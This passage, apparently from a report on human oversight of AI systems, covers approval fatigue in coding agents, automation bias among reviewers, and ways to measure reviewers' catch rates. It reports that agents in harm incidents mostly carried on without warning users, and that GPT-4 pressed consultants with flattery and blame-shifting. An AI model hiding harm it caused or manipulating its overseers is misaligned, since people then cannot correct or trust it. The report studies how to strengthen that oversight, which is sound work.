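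The 290 reports show the harm a careless approval can do. Among the reports of actual or demonstrated harm where the outcome was known, 40% involved a loss that nobody could fully recover. In 68% of those where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had happened, so users couldn't count on it to warn them. Most of the blame doesn't fall on users, though. Mistakes by the model contributed to the problem in 168 reports, and weak protections in the surrounding software in 218. The reports can't show how often approval fails, because people post about disasters and not about sessions where nothing goes wrong.

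Zhong and colleagues propose that users review an agent's actions once they can see what changed. Their system, YoloFS, holds back an agent's changes to files until the user has looked at them together, and interrupts earlier only when the agent tries to open something sensitive. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and interrupted the user less. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden damage, the agent noticed and undid the harm itself. In the other three, the changes stayed on hold for the user to reject. This approach suits files because a computer can keep the old version, but an email or a bank transfer cannot be undone this way.

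Some tools use a person's past decisions to predict what they would allow. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect tiredness or a deadline rather than a considered preference. For example, a handler who has clicked "approve" on 50 small refunds at the end of a shift hasn't necessarily decided that the agent should make the next one alone.

### Do experienced users supervise better, or just less?

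Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports how people's supervision of Claude Code changes with experience. Among people who had used it fewer than 50 times, about 20% of sessions ran with full automatic approval. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Yet users with much more experience also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A *turn* is one stretch of work, from when Claude starts until it finishes, asks a question or the user stops it.

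Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users approve each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. In the company's view, good oversight requires being able to intervene when it matters, not approving every action. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* discusses the same numbers but calls the rise in interruptions slight, and points out that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run without interruption.

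Some evidence suggests that experienced developers leave most of an agent's turns alone out of skill rather than inattention. They interrupt more often, which would be unlikely if they had simply stopped paying attention, and they may know which signs of trouble to look for. Leaving most turns alone is also sensible if most are fine, and the typical turn lasts only about 45 seconds.

Interruptions are a poor measure of vigilance. Users supplied missing technical context or a correction in only 32% of them. In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. Someone who approves each action can also stop a bad one by refusing it, which doesn't count as an interruption. Once approval prompts are off, interrupting is the only way to stop the agent during a turn, so the increase may come from users interrupting actions they would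 otherwise have refused. If so, an interruption rate of 9% could represent less intervention than before.

The comparison is also between newer and more experienced users, who may be different kinds of people. The data cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February had averaged around five a day. People who disliked the tool or had a bad accident with it may have stopped using it long before then. Claude Code asks about each action by default, so some of the rise in automatic approval is probably just people finding the setting.

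Anthropic doesn't report how many harmful actions got past each group, which would settle the question. The closest evidence it reports is about its own staff, whose success rate on their hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025 while their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Less intervention can therefore accompany better results, but because the tool was improving at the same time, these figures can't show that the staff had become better supervisors.

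On present evidence, the change seems a reasonable adaptation for work that people can undo, but a lapse for work that they can't. A developer who lets an agent edit code freely and reads the changes before releasing them still checks the work, but later. Someone who lets an agent send customer emails freely has removed the check, because a message may have gone before they interrupt.

Irreversible actions seem to be rare. When Anthropic had Claude classify nearly a million actions by agents that its customers had built, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. If that held for a session of 200 actions, the agent would need to request approval for one or two, and the reviewer could spend several minutes on each. An office that handles claims or correspondence would have a higher share of irreversible actions than a software team. The office's software would also have to identify these actions reliably,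 and the reviewer would still have to open report.csv before approving the action.

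## Why reviewers approve wrong recommendations

A claims handler can read the right page of the right file and still approve a payment the insurer doesn't owe. Experiments suggest several causes: reviewers are swayed by the model's answer or its persuasive wording, they lack knowledge or time, corrections take effort, and errors are rare. In an office these causes usually act together, so it is hard to tell which one led to a particular wrong approval. Experimenters can vary one cause at a time, but many have used simulated or older systems, whose errors may be easier to spot than those of current models.

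### The pull of the model's answer

Suppose a handler would have paid £800 on a claim, sees the model recommend £1,200 and settles on £1,000. Psychologists describe this movement with the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer) = (1,000 − 800) / (1,200 − 800) = 0.5

A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and 1 means adopting it completely. Moving halfway is often sensible, because averaging two independent estimates tends to cancel some of the error in each. But moving halfway becomes a problem when people move as far towards bad advice as towards good.

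*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 28 pathology staff, just over half of whom had more than 15 years' experience. The staff estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then did so again two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. In their second answers, their own earlier estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had 0.44. They moved towards the AI's estimate whether or not that made their answer more accurate.

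On average, the AI still made their estimates more accurate. The result looks worse when estimates are judged by whether they fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. In 38 of 560 judgements, participants switched from the right side to the wrong one after wrong advice, and in 29 they switched from wrong to right after right advice. The researchers describe the 38 as a 7% rate of automation bias. But the 560 include images on which the AI was right, so the rate among wrong suggestions must have been higher. However, nobody repeated the task without the AI, so the study can't show whether some of the switches were just the ordinary inconsistency of people who judge the same image twice.

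Advice from a person can mislead in much the same way. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI in diagnosis, describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labeled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount under both labels.

Reviewers can also read too much into the absence of a warning. Sánchez describes a small eye-tracking study of ten British breast-screening readers, who worked with and without AI prompts. On the cases the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The test set deliberately contained far more AI errors than normal.

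### Gaps in the reviewer's knowledge

How far people follow wrong advice depends partly on whether they know enough to recognise it as wrong. The best-known experiment on this did not involve a language model. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested grade, supposedly from an AI system that was in fact simulated. The first ten suggestions were right, which made the system look credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

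A more recent simulation, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026), gave 20 trainee radiologists written descriptions of 15 invented breast cases. ChatGPT-4 Turbo generated the cases and the estimates of cancer risk. Each case had two versions, one with an estimate that agreed with two expert radiologists and one with an estimate that was designed to conflict with them. Each trainee saw one version of each case and chose what to do next, such as a biopsy or more imaging.

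| Study | Readers | Accuracy with right advice | Accuracy with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| | Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| | Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | Early-stage trainees | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| | Advanced trainees | 90.7% | 89.3% |

The very experienced radiologists resisted wrong advice best, but still misgraded more than half of the mammograms that came with it. Since every image came with a suggestion, the study doesn't show how they would have done alone. The gap between the two columns combines the benefit of right advice with the harm of wrong advice. Sánchez adds that 12 wrong suggestions in 40 is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use, and that the readings had no consequences for patients.

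The advanced trainees had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, and they seem to have known what to do regardless of the estimate. The early-stage trainees did worst on cancer cases, where mistakes mattered most. Their accuracy on these cases fell from 92% with right advice to 48% with wrong advice. They had somewhat less confidence in the estimate when it was wrong, with a median of 3 out of 5, compared with 4 when it was right. The advanced trainees' confidence fell much further, from 5 to 1. The study had only ten people in each group and no real patients, so these figures are only a rough guide to the size of the effect.

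*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a similar pattern for brain scans on which an AI had marked aneurysms (bulges in an artery) that weren't there. Inexperienced readers rated the scans "unremarkable" in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI.

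Outside medicine, whether readers catch an error depends on the kind of error as well as their experience. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. The researchers had planted the errors. Participants caught 82% of spelling-type errors, such as confused digits, and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of figures that broke the rules for what to count. Those rules were printed at the bottom of every screen, so showing people a rule doesn't ensure that they understand how it applies.

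General knowledge about AI may not be enough for reviewers to catch wrong recommendations. According to Sánchez, physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training reasoned less accurately when a model's suggestions contained planted errors.

### Faulty logic that looks right

Some errors get past people who have all the relevant knowledge. Programmers catch bugs with an *assertion*, a line of code stating a condition that must be true. If the condition is false, the program stops and reports an error, so a faulty assertion can report an error in code that works.

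Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, give the example of a function that takes two lists and returns the items they share, in order and without repeats. If the first list is 1, 1, 2 and the second is 1, 4, the correct result is a single 1. A model wrote an assertion that builds its own version of the answer and requires the two to match. It works through the first list and keeps each number that is also in the second list and appears exactly once in the function's result:

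- The first 1 is in the second list and appears once in the result, so it stays.
- The second 1 passes the same two tests, so it stays too.
- The 2 isn't in the second list, so it goes.

The assertion's version is therefore 1, 1, which doesn't match the correct result, so the assertion reports an error even though the function worked correctly. The assertion counts repeats in the result, which has none, instead of in the first list, so the phrase "exactly once" only looks like a safeguard against repeats. Only 10% of the programmers who saw this assertion recognised that it was wrong, while 92% of those who saw a correct one for the same function recognised that it was right.

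Across 26 functions, 86 programmers caught only 49% of the incorrect assertions and wrongly rejected 26% of the correct ones. They rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5 regardless of whether the assertion was correct or whether they had judged it correctly. About half the assertions were incorrect, so the rarity of errors can't explain why the programmers missed so many.

More experienced programmers did no better than less experienced ones, unlike more experienced radiologists. This may be because a reviewer sees the fault only by working through an example, and experts can skip that step as easily as beginners. Kaufman and colleagues asked ten more programmers to think aloud as they judged five assertions each. These programmers looked for counterexamples mostly to confirm a suspicion they already had, so they were less likely to test an assertion that seemed right from the start.

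### Fluent wording and explanations

A model can write a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that citations, orderly structure and an assured tone make an answer resemble an expert's work, which can lead people to assume it is reliable. This is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. Sánchez found no study that tested whether fluent language makes automation bias worse.

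Kaufman and colleagues showed programmers assertions, some of which came with a comment in plain English. Accurate comments did not significantly improve the programmers' judgement, although programmers spent about 20 seconds longer on assertions that had one. Some comments left out a condition, for instance by saying that the result must be sorted but not that repeats are forbidden. With these incomplete comments, programmers were right 54.3% of the time, compared with 62.7% when there was no comment. That gap may be chance, but they did significantly worse than with accurate comments. They were also more confident with incomplete comments than with none, rating their confidence 4.25 out of 5 instead of 3.99.

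Explanations seem to help when they make an error easier to find. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research in which explanations reduced overreliance when checking the answer was easier than doing the task alone. In the travel claim, a link to the line in the hospital letter that gives the diagnosis date would help the handler find the mistake, because they could compare the two dates in seconds. They would still miss it if the explanation were only a paragraph on why a heart condition counts as serious.

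Sánchez suggests that the same difference may explain why AI has helped more with medical images than with diagnosis as a whole. A doctor can check a mark on a mammogram by looking at the marked area, but checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. No trial has tested this explanation.

Other results fit the idea reasonably well. The approval screens that worked best in the invoice experiment gave people facts to compare with the user's instruction. The web agent's checklist gave people ready-made ticks and mainly raised their confidence. A tick or a paraphrase gives the reviewer another statement to trust, and Sánchez points out that explanations generated after the fact may not reflect how the software reached its answer. *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists’ performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* reports a benefit from explanations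 in medical imaging, but it tested only four radiologists.

### The effort of correcting a mistake

A reviewer who suspects an error may still approve the recommendation if objecting takes more work. In the emissions experiment, all participants could mark a figure as wrong, but half of them then had to type in the correct one. Beck and colleagues found that this half approved more of the wrong figures and rejected fewer of the correct ones.

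Overall accuracy didn't fall, because the two changes offset each other. It was 68% in the group that had to supply corrections, compared with 66% in the other group, but the difference disappeared after adjustment for participants' characteristics. An insurer loses far more from a wrong approval than from a wrong rejection, so it would miss the problem if it looked only at accuracy. If approving takes one click and rejecting opens a form with five boxes, the software encourages wrong approvals.

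A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference, perhaps because it was only 75 pence or because lack of effort wasn't the problem. An early run of three wrong suggestions didn't make people noticeably more careful with the next seven either. Attitudes to AI mattered more. People who viewed AI favourably approved more wrong figures, while sceptics were more accurate overall, even though they rejected more correct ones. But the researchers could only measure these attitudes, not assign them, so something else about the sceptics may explain their results.

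### Rare errors

People are more likely to miss something they seldom see. Researchers call this the *prevalence effect* and have found it in airport baggage screening and medical imaging. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted pictures of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. The students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average when only one picture in ten showed one, and a smaller share when cancerous cells were more common.

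The students knew the proportions, so part of this was reasonable. When nine cells in ten are harmless, answering "harmless" in doubtful cases produces more right answers. But doing so is a bad habit for a reviewer whose misses do much more harm than false alarms.

A second or third opinion doesn't necessarily solve the problem. If three reviewers work independently and each has a probability *p* of catching a fault, the chance that at least two of them catch it is

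*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*).

If three reviewers judge independently and each has a 70% chance of catching a fault, a majority will catch it 78% of the time. But if each has only a 30% chance, a majority will catch it just 22% of the time, less often than a single reviewer would. Similarly, Epping and colleagues found that a majority of seven students missed more of the rarest cancerous cells than a typical student did alone. A team could instead stop a payment whenever any one of three reviewers objects. If each reviewer catches 30% of faults, this would catch about 66% of them, but it would also stop more sound payments.

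Better models make errors rarer, so the same effect could lower reviewers' catch rate. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that checking very accurate output can therefore cost more, and cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which employers must pay supervisors more to stay vigilant as AI improves. Even so, a better model can let fewer errors through. If the insurer's error rate fell from 4% to 1%, its 50,000 claims a year would contain 500 faults. That is half the number the handlers missed before, so wrong approvals would fall even if the handlers caught none. But wrong approvals can rise if the volume of work grows. In an example from *Flow-by-Flow*, a review agency's error rate halves while applications triple, so harmful approvals rise by half.

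### Time pressure

The evidence on time pressure is unclear. Rosbach and colleagues gave participants only ten seconds for half of the tissue images, and the AI's weight in the final estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48. Participants switched from a right estimate to a wrong one 19 times in 280 judgements both with and without the limit. Those wrong estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the limit and 19.4 without it, but with 19 cases on each side, that difference is only suggestive. Earlier studies conflict, with some finding that people rely more on automation when rushed and others that they rely on it less.

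Programmers who caught a faulty assertion took an average of 123 seconds, while those who accepted one took 97. The extra time could be a result of catching the fault rather than the reason for it, because someone who notices a problem needs time to confirm it. Beck and colleagues found that people who spent longer on the task approved fewer faulty figures but also rejected more correct ones.

The ten-second countdown in the pathology experiment is also a poor model of the time pressure a handler faces with forty claims in the afternoon queue. A handler who falls behind can skip the hospital letter, an option participants in the experiment didn't have, and approval fatigue makes skipping it more tempting as the day goes on.

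### Models that argue back

A reviewer who doubts a recommendation may ask the model to justify it, and may then drop a sound objection because the reply is persuasive. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes field research by Randazzo, Kellogg and colleagues on 72 employees of Boston Consulting Group. The consultants used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged all 4,339 prompts, and in many of them the consultants questioned the model's suggestions.

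GPT-4 typically kept its original conclusion and defended it more forcefully as the consultants questioned it. It first supplied more statistics. When questioned further, it apologized, flattered the consultants and promised transparency. Later replies combined claims of credibility with logical arguments and friendly "we" language. Some replies shifted the blame, such as "it seems you did not provide any financial data." Randazzo worries that users come to accept the output because the model has persuaded them or because they are tired of questioning it.

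Walsh doesn't say how many consultants dropped a correct objection, so the account is better evidence that they faced pressure than that they gave in to it. Downes, who writes about education technology, objects that the study used the 2023 version of GPT-4 and doubts that the task had a correct answer. If it didn't, defending a recommendation is not obviously a fault.

Models can also back down too easily. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) tested several models and found that, on average, a full rebuttal persuaded them 56.1% of the time, while one casual style of objection persuaded them 84.5% of the time. A reviewer therefore learns little from whether a model defends its answer or backs down. A handler who thinks that the father's illness began before the customer bought her policy can settle the question with the hospital letter, since the model might defend a wrong date or abandon a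 correct one.

### Rejecting good advice

Reviewers also reject correct recommendations, as the programmers did with about a quarter of the correct assertions. In a trial that Sánchez describes, 50 physicians worked through complex written cases, some with GPT-4 and some without. Those with the model scored a median of 76% and those without it 74%, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians evidently didn't benefit from much of what the model could have told them. They may have anchored on their own first diagnosis, rather than on the model's answer, and dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it. They may also have asked the model the wrong questions. The trial couldn't distinguish between these explanations.

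Seeing a tool fail can put people off using it. When people judge an algorithm's mistakes more harshly than a human adviser's, researchers call this *algorithm aversion*. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), participants gave an AI an average rating of 95 when it detected everyone, but around 70 when it missed people who were barely visible.

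*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) measured what people would pay to use an AI tool after seeing it fail. In the study, 577 US adults saw ten attempts by the tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five went wrong. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 for each success.

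| Errors seen in ten attempts | Average bid | Expected winnings at the success rate seen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| 3 | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 5 | $0.21 | $0.25 |

People bid less when they saw more errors, but their bids fell by only six cents while the expected winnings fell by 20 cents. Those who had seen the best version of the tool undervalued it the most. Some caution was reasonable, because they had to write the instructions for the new diagrams themselves and might have gotten worse results than those in the demonstration.

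The researchers had also expected people to judge failures on easy diagrams more harshly, but the average bids were $0.23 after easy failures and $0.25 after hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance. If reviewers respond in the same way, they may trust the model less overall after an error without learning where it is weak. A handler who has caught the model misreading a date would do better to check dates more carefully than to doubt every payment.

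## Measuring how well a reviewer judges

The easiest figure for an insurer to collect about its handlers is the *overturn rate*, the share of recommendations they change or reject, because the claims software already holds the data. But an overturn rate of 2% could mean that the model is good or that the handlers have stopped paying attention.

### Why the overturn rate misleads

In this invented example, two teams each review 1,000 recommendations from different models.

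| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty recommendations | 20 | 100 |
| Faulty ones overturned | 18 | 15 |
| Sound ones overturned | 2 | 5 |
| Overturn rate | 2% | 2% |
| Wrong approvals | 2 | 85 |

If *p* is the share of recommendations that are faulty, *C* the catch rate and *F* the false-alarm rate, then

overturn rate = *pC* + (1 − *p*)*F*.

The insurer knows only the total, and many combinations of the other three numbers produce it.

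Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes. The company takes the 97% as a sign of approval fatigue, though it accepts that most prompts probably concern safe commands. The higher rejection rate for plans doesn't show whether fatigue explains the 97%, because people can reject a safe plan when they want something different.

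Overturned recommendations are still worth recording. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), asks organisations in its guidance *Human review* to log each override and the reason for it. If handlers write "missed an airline refund" thirty times in a month, the insurer learns that the model repeatedly misses these refunds, but not how many the handlers missed too.

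### Planted errors and re-worked samples

To estimate the catch rate, the insurer needs recommendations that it knows are faulty. It can create them by deliberately adding faults, called *planted errors*, to the model's output, and then count how many of these recommendations the handlers stop.

In an Anthropic coding study with 1,053 paid testers, one permission prompt partway through each session displayed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The share who refused was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. This is much better evidence of inattention than the 97% approval rate. However, the testers had none of their own work at risk, and Anthropic was making the case for its own automatic check. Anthropic also doesn't report how often testers refused harmless commands, so the catch rate can't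 be compared with a false-alarm rate.

To estimate how many faults its model makes on its own, which planted errors can't show, the insurer can have a second handler re-work a random sample of claims from the original documents, without seeing the recommendation or the first handler's decision. Comparing the two handlers' decisions can reveal wrong approvals and wrong rejections. A third person should settle disagreements, since the second handler makes mistakes too.

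Re-working claims is slow and finds few faults. In 200 claims with a fault rate of 2%, it would find about four, too few to estimate a catch rate. Even if a sample of 300 approved claims contains no wrong approvals, the true rate of wrong approvals could still be as high as about 1%.

Re-working a sample also can't replace ordinary review where the law requires a person to take part in each decision. Draft guidance from the regulator, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), explains that for automated decisions with significant effects on people, ad hoc spot checks don't count as meaningful human involvement, because some decisions are never checked.

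### Separating ability from readiness to object

One handler may catch more faults than another because they are better at telling faulty recommendations from sound ones, or just because they object more often. *Signal detection theory*, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint or ambiguous signals, separates these two explanations by combining the insurer's catch rate and false-alarm rate for each handler. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes applying the theory to people who oversee AI.

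The theory assumes that each recommendation gives the handler some impression of how wrong it looks. The impressions from sound recommendations form a bell curve, and those from faulty ones form a second bell curve, further towards "looks wrong". The curves overlap because some faulty recommendations look fine and some sound ones look odd. The handler sets a threshold and objects to every recommendation that looks more wrong than that.

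The distance between the peaks of the two curves is the handler's *sensitivity*, written *d′* and pronounced "d-prime":

*d′* = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate).

Here *z* converts a percentage into the point on a standard bell curve that has that percentage of the area below it. The point is measured in standard deviations (the usual unit of spread) from the middle. Half the area lies below the middle, so *z*(50%) is 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation above the middle, so *z*(84%) is about 1, and *z*(16%) is about −1. Spreadsheets usually call this function NORM.S.INV.

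The subtraction works because *z*(catch rate) is the distance from the handler's line to the peak for faulty recommendations, and *z*(false-alarm rate) is the distance from the same line to the peak for sound ones. Subtracting the second from the first cancels out the line's position and leaves the distance between the peaks. A handler with a *d′* of 0 can't tell faulty recommendations from sound ones at all.

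The position of the line shows the handler's readiness to object. Researchers call it the *criterion*:

*c* = −½ [*z*(catch rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)].

When *c* is 0, the line is halfway between the peaks. A positive *c* means the handler is reluctant to object, and a negative *c* means the handler objects readily.

A simple accuracy score mixes a reviewer's ability to tell sound recommendations from faulty ones with their readiness to reject. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which five language models checked restaurant recommendations, some of which came with an account of the steps behind them. As the accounts grew more detailed, the share of sound recommendations that one model rejected rose from 58% to 96%, while the models as a group still caught nearly every planted error. If half the recommendations were faulty, that model's accuracy would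 have fallen from about 71% to 52%, which looks like a loss of skill. The paper attributes the change to a greater readiness to reject.

### Twelve experts and 26 planted errors

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested whether people with teaching experience could catch errors in an AI's ratings of teaching videos. Twelve experts watched 12 videos and scored each on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw the AI's score and reasons for each quality, rated their agreement from 1 to 5, and could revise their own score. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. They warned the experts that the AI could be wrong, but didn't tell them that any scores had been changed.

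The analysis covered 26 valid planted errors, nine of them too generous and 17 too harsh. An agreement rating of 1 or 2 counted as a catch. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors, and gave equally low ratings to 10% of the AI's sound scores. Therefore

*d′* = *z*(44%) − *z*(10%) = −0.15 − (−1.28) = 1.13.

The peaks are only a little more than one standard deviation apart, so the curves overlap a great deal. A *c* of 0.72 means the experts were reluctant to object. That reluctance partly reflects the researchers' cut-off, since counting a rating of 3 as a catch would have raised both rates. Their main measure, which doesn't depend on the cut-off, is how often a planted error received lower agreement than a sound score. This happened 77% of the time, close to the 79% that a *d′* of 1.13 implies.

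The experts caught 29% of the errors that were off by two points, 41% of those off by three and 55% of those off by four. With the same 10% false-alarm rate, *d′* would be 0.73 for the smallest errors and 1.41 for the largest. A reviewer's *d′* therefore applies only to the set of errors used in the test, and a tester can raise it by planting larger ones.

Experts often noticed a planted error without revising their own scores. They changed 21% of their scores where the AI's score was a planted error and 17% where it was sound. Keeping a score was not necessarily a mistake, because the experts had scored the videos before seeing the AI's opinion, and an expert who was already right should ignore a wrong score. But a handler in an office can doubt a payment and still approve it, so a test of handlers should record whether they approved the payment as well as whether they doubted it.

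The experts agreed only moderately in their scores before they saw the AI's, and a single researcher who could see the AI's comments set the reference scores. Some of the "false alarms" may therefore be reasonable differences of opinion. The main result held under four other ways of setting the reference scores, so it is fairly unlikely that one person's judgement produced it.

### Better judgement or more suspicion?

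In the experiment on approval screens, volunteers who saw more information caught more unsafe requests but also rejected more legitimate ones. Applying the formulas to Hossain and colleagues' counts shows how much of the change came from better judgement.

| Screen | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 45.0% | 8.3% | 1.26 | 0.75 |
| Exact action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 1.45 | 0.56 |
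| Full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 1.60 | 0.35 |
| Statement of consequences | 75.8% | 14.2% | 1.77 | 0.19 |

People who saw the statement of consequences were better at telling the two kinds of request apart than people who saw the plain prompt, and they were also more willing to reject requests. If they had kept their *d′* of 1.77 but been only as willing to reject as the plain-prompt group, they would have caught about 55% of the unsafe requests instead of 76%. About two-thirds of the improvement in the catch rate therefore came from their greater willingness to reject.

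The rise in *d′* is also less certain than it looks in the table. Assuming every decision is independent, the increase is roughly 0.51 ± 0.54, and the true margin is probably wider because each person made 12 decisions. The screen may still have mostly made people more suspicious.

Each row of the table pools the decisions of 20 people as if they were one reviewer, which can understate how well they judge individually. If one handler catches 97.7% of faults with a false-alarm rate of 50%, and another catches 50% with a false-alarm rate of 2.3%, each has a *d′* of 2. Pooling their decisions equally gives rates of about 74% and 26%, and a *d′* of only 1.28. A team with a low pooled *d′* may therefore consist of capable people who disagree about when to object, and they may need a clearer acceptance standard more than better checking skills.

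The formula for *d′* also assumes that the two bell curves have the same spread. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, asked 31 airport screeners to examine bags normally and then to object more readily. Their *d′* fell, although a valid measure of ability should have stayed the same. The researchers recommend also calculating a version that allows for unequal spread:

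*d*ₐ = √(2 / (1 + *s*²)) × [*z*(catch rate) − *s* × *z*(false-alarm rate)],

where *s* is the spread of the curve for sound cases divided by the spread of the curve for faulty ones. They suggest 0.5 for X-ray screening. With that value, *d*ₐ rises from 0.72 for the plain prompt to 1.57 for the statement of consequences, so the improvement in judgement looks larger. Nobody has established the right value of *s* for approval prompts.

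Each of these scores reflects both the reviewer and the working conditions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists poor interfaces and too little time among the things that stop people from detecting warning signs. An insurer that finds a low *d′* should check the interface and the size of the queue before blaming the handler.

### What happens when faults are rare

Suppose the insurer's handlers review 1,000 recommendations, 2% of them faulty, with the same catch and false-alarm rates as the teaching experts.

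| | Flagged | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 9 | 11 | 20 |
| Sound | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 107 | 893 | 1,000 |

Only about one flag in 12 is a real fault, and the handlers miss more than half the faults. A manager might still think they are strict, because the overturn rate is 10.7%, more than five times the fault rate. Accuracy is misleading too, because the handlers make the right decision on 89% of the recommendations, whereas someone who approved all of them unread would be right on 98%.

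With the costs from the insurer's earlier calculation, the 11 wrong approvals lose £13,200 and the 98 wrong rejections lose £3,920. Checking 1,000 claims at £6 each brings the total to £23,120. Approving everything unchecked would cost £24,000, so review by these handlers would save only £880.

The real result could be worse because of the prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in 100 did. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report them, but their ability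 to tell targets from non-targets didn't reliably change.

A test in which a quarter or half of the cases contain planted errors is therefore likely to overstate the catch rate in ordinary work. The *d′* from such a test should change less in ordinary work, but it doesn't measure how much evidence of an error a handler will need before flagging a case. People in these experiments searched images rather than read claims. The smaller studies also tended to report larger shifts, so the average effect may be exaggerated. The shift was larger when people learned after each case whether they had been right. Most handlers get little such feedback, so their reluctance to flag errors may increase less than it did in the laboratory.

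### Confidence and the Brier score

Handlers who know which of their decisions are shaky can refer those cases to a colleague. To measure this, a test can ask for the probability that each decision is right and calculate the *Brier score*:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. A score of 0 is perfect, and saying 50% every time gives 0.25.

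Suppose three handlers each make five decisions, four right and one wrong.

| Handler | Confidence in the four right decisions | Confidence in the wrong one | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | 100% | 100% | 0.20 |
| Ben | 80% | 80% | 0.16 |
| Carla | 95% | 55% | 0.06 |

Asha is overconfident. Ben is calibrated, since he says 80% and is right 80% of the time, but his answers don't show which claim needs another look, while Carla's do. The programmers who judged assertions were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right, so their confidence didn't show which assertions needed another look either. They were also overconfident.

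In the experiment on approval screens, the Brier score improved from 0.210 with the plain prompt to 0.143 with the statement of consequences. Hossain and colleagues describe people's confidence as better calibrated, but the score also improves when people are right more often. With the plain prompt, 68.3% of decisions were right, and anyone who stated 68.3% confidence every time would have scored about 0.217. With the statement of consequences, 80.8% were right, and stating 80.8% every time would have scored about 0.155. The volunteers did only slightly better than this with either screen, so most of the improvement probably came from better decisions rather than from knowing which decisions to doubt.

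### How many planted errors a test needs

If a handler catches 14 of 20 planted errors, the catch rate is 70%. The approximate 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 20) = 0.20,

or 20 percentage points either way. The handler's true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 90%. A colleague who catches 17 may be no better. Narrowing the margin to 10 points takes about 80 planted errors, and narrowing it to five takes more than 300.

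Few employers can plant enough dangerous commands to measure each reviewer, but they can measure a team. Anthropic gave each tester only one dangerous command, which is too few to learn much about any individual. Across all 1,053 testers, though, the margin of error on the 13.6% figure is only about two percentage points.

Small tests also produce perfect scores, from which *d′* can't be calculated because *z*(100%) is infinite. One common correction, which Caruso and colleagues used, replaces a perfect score on *N* cases with 1 − 1/(2*N*), so 20 catches out of 20 count as 97.5%. The false-alarm rate needs a similar correction if the handler never objects to a sound recommendation. The test also needs enough sound cases to make that rate worth calculating.

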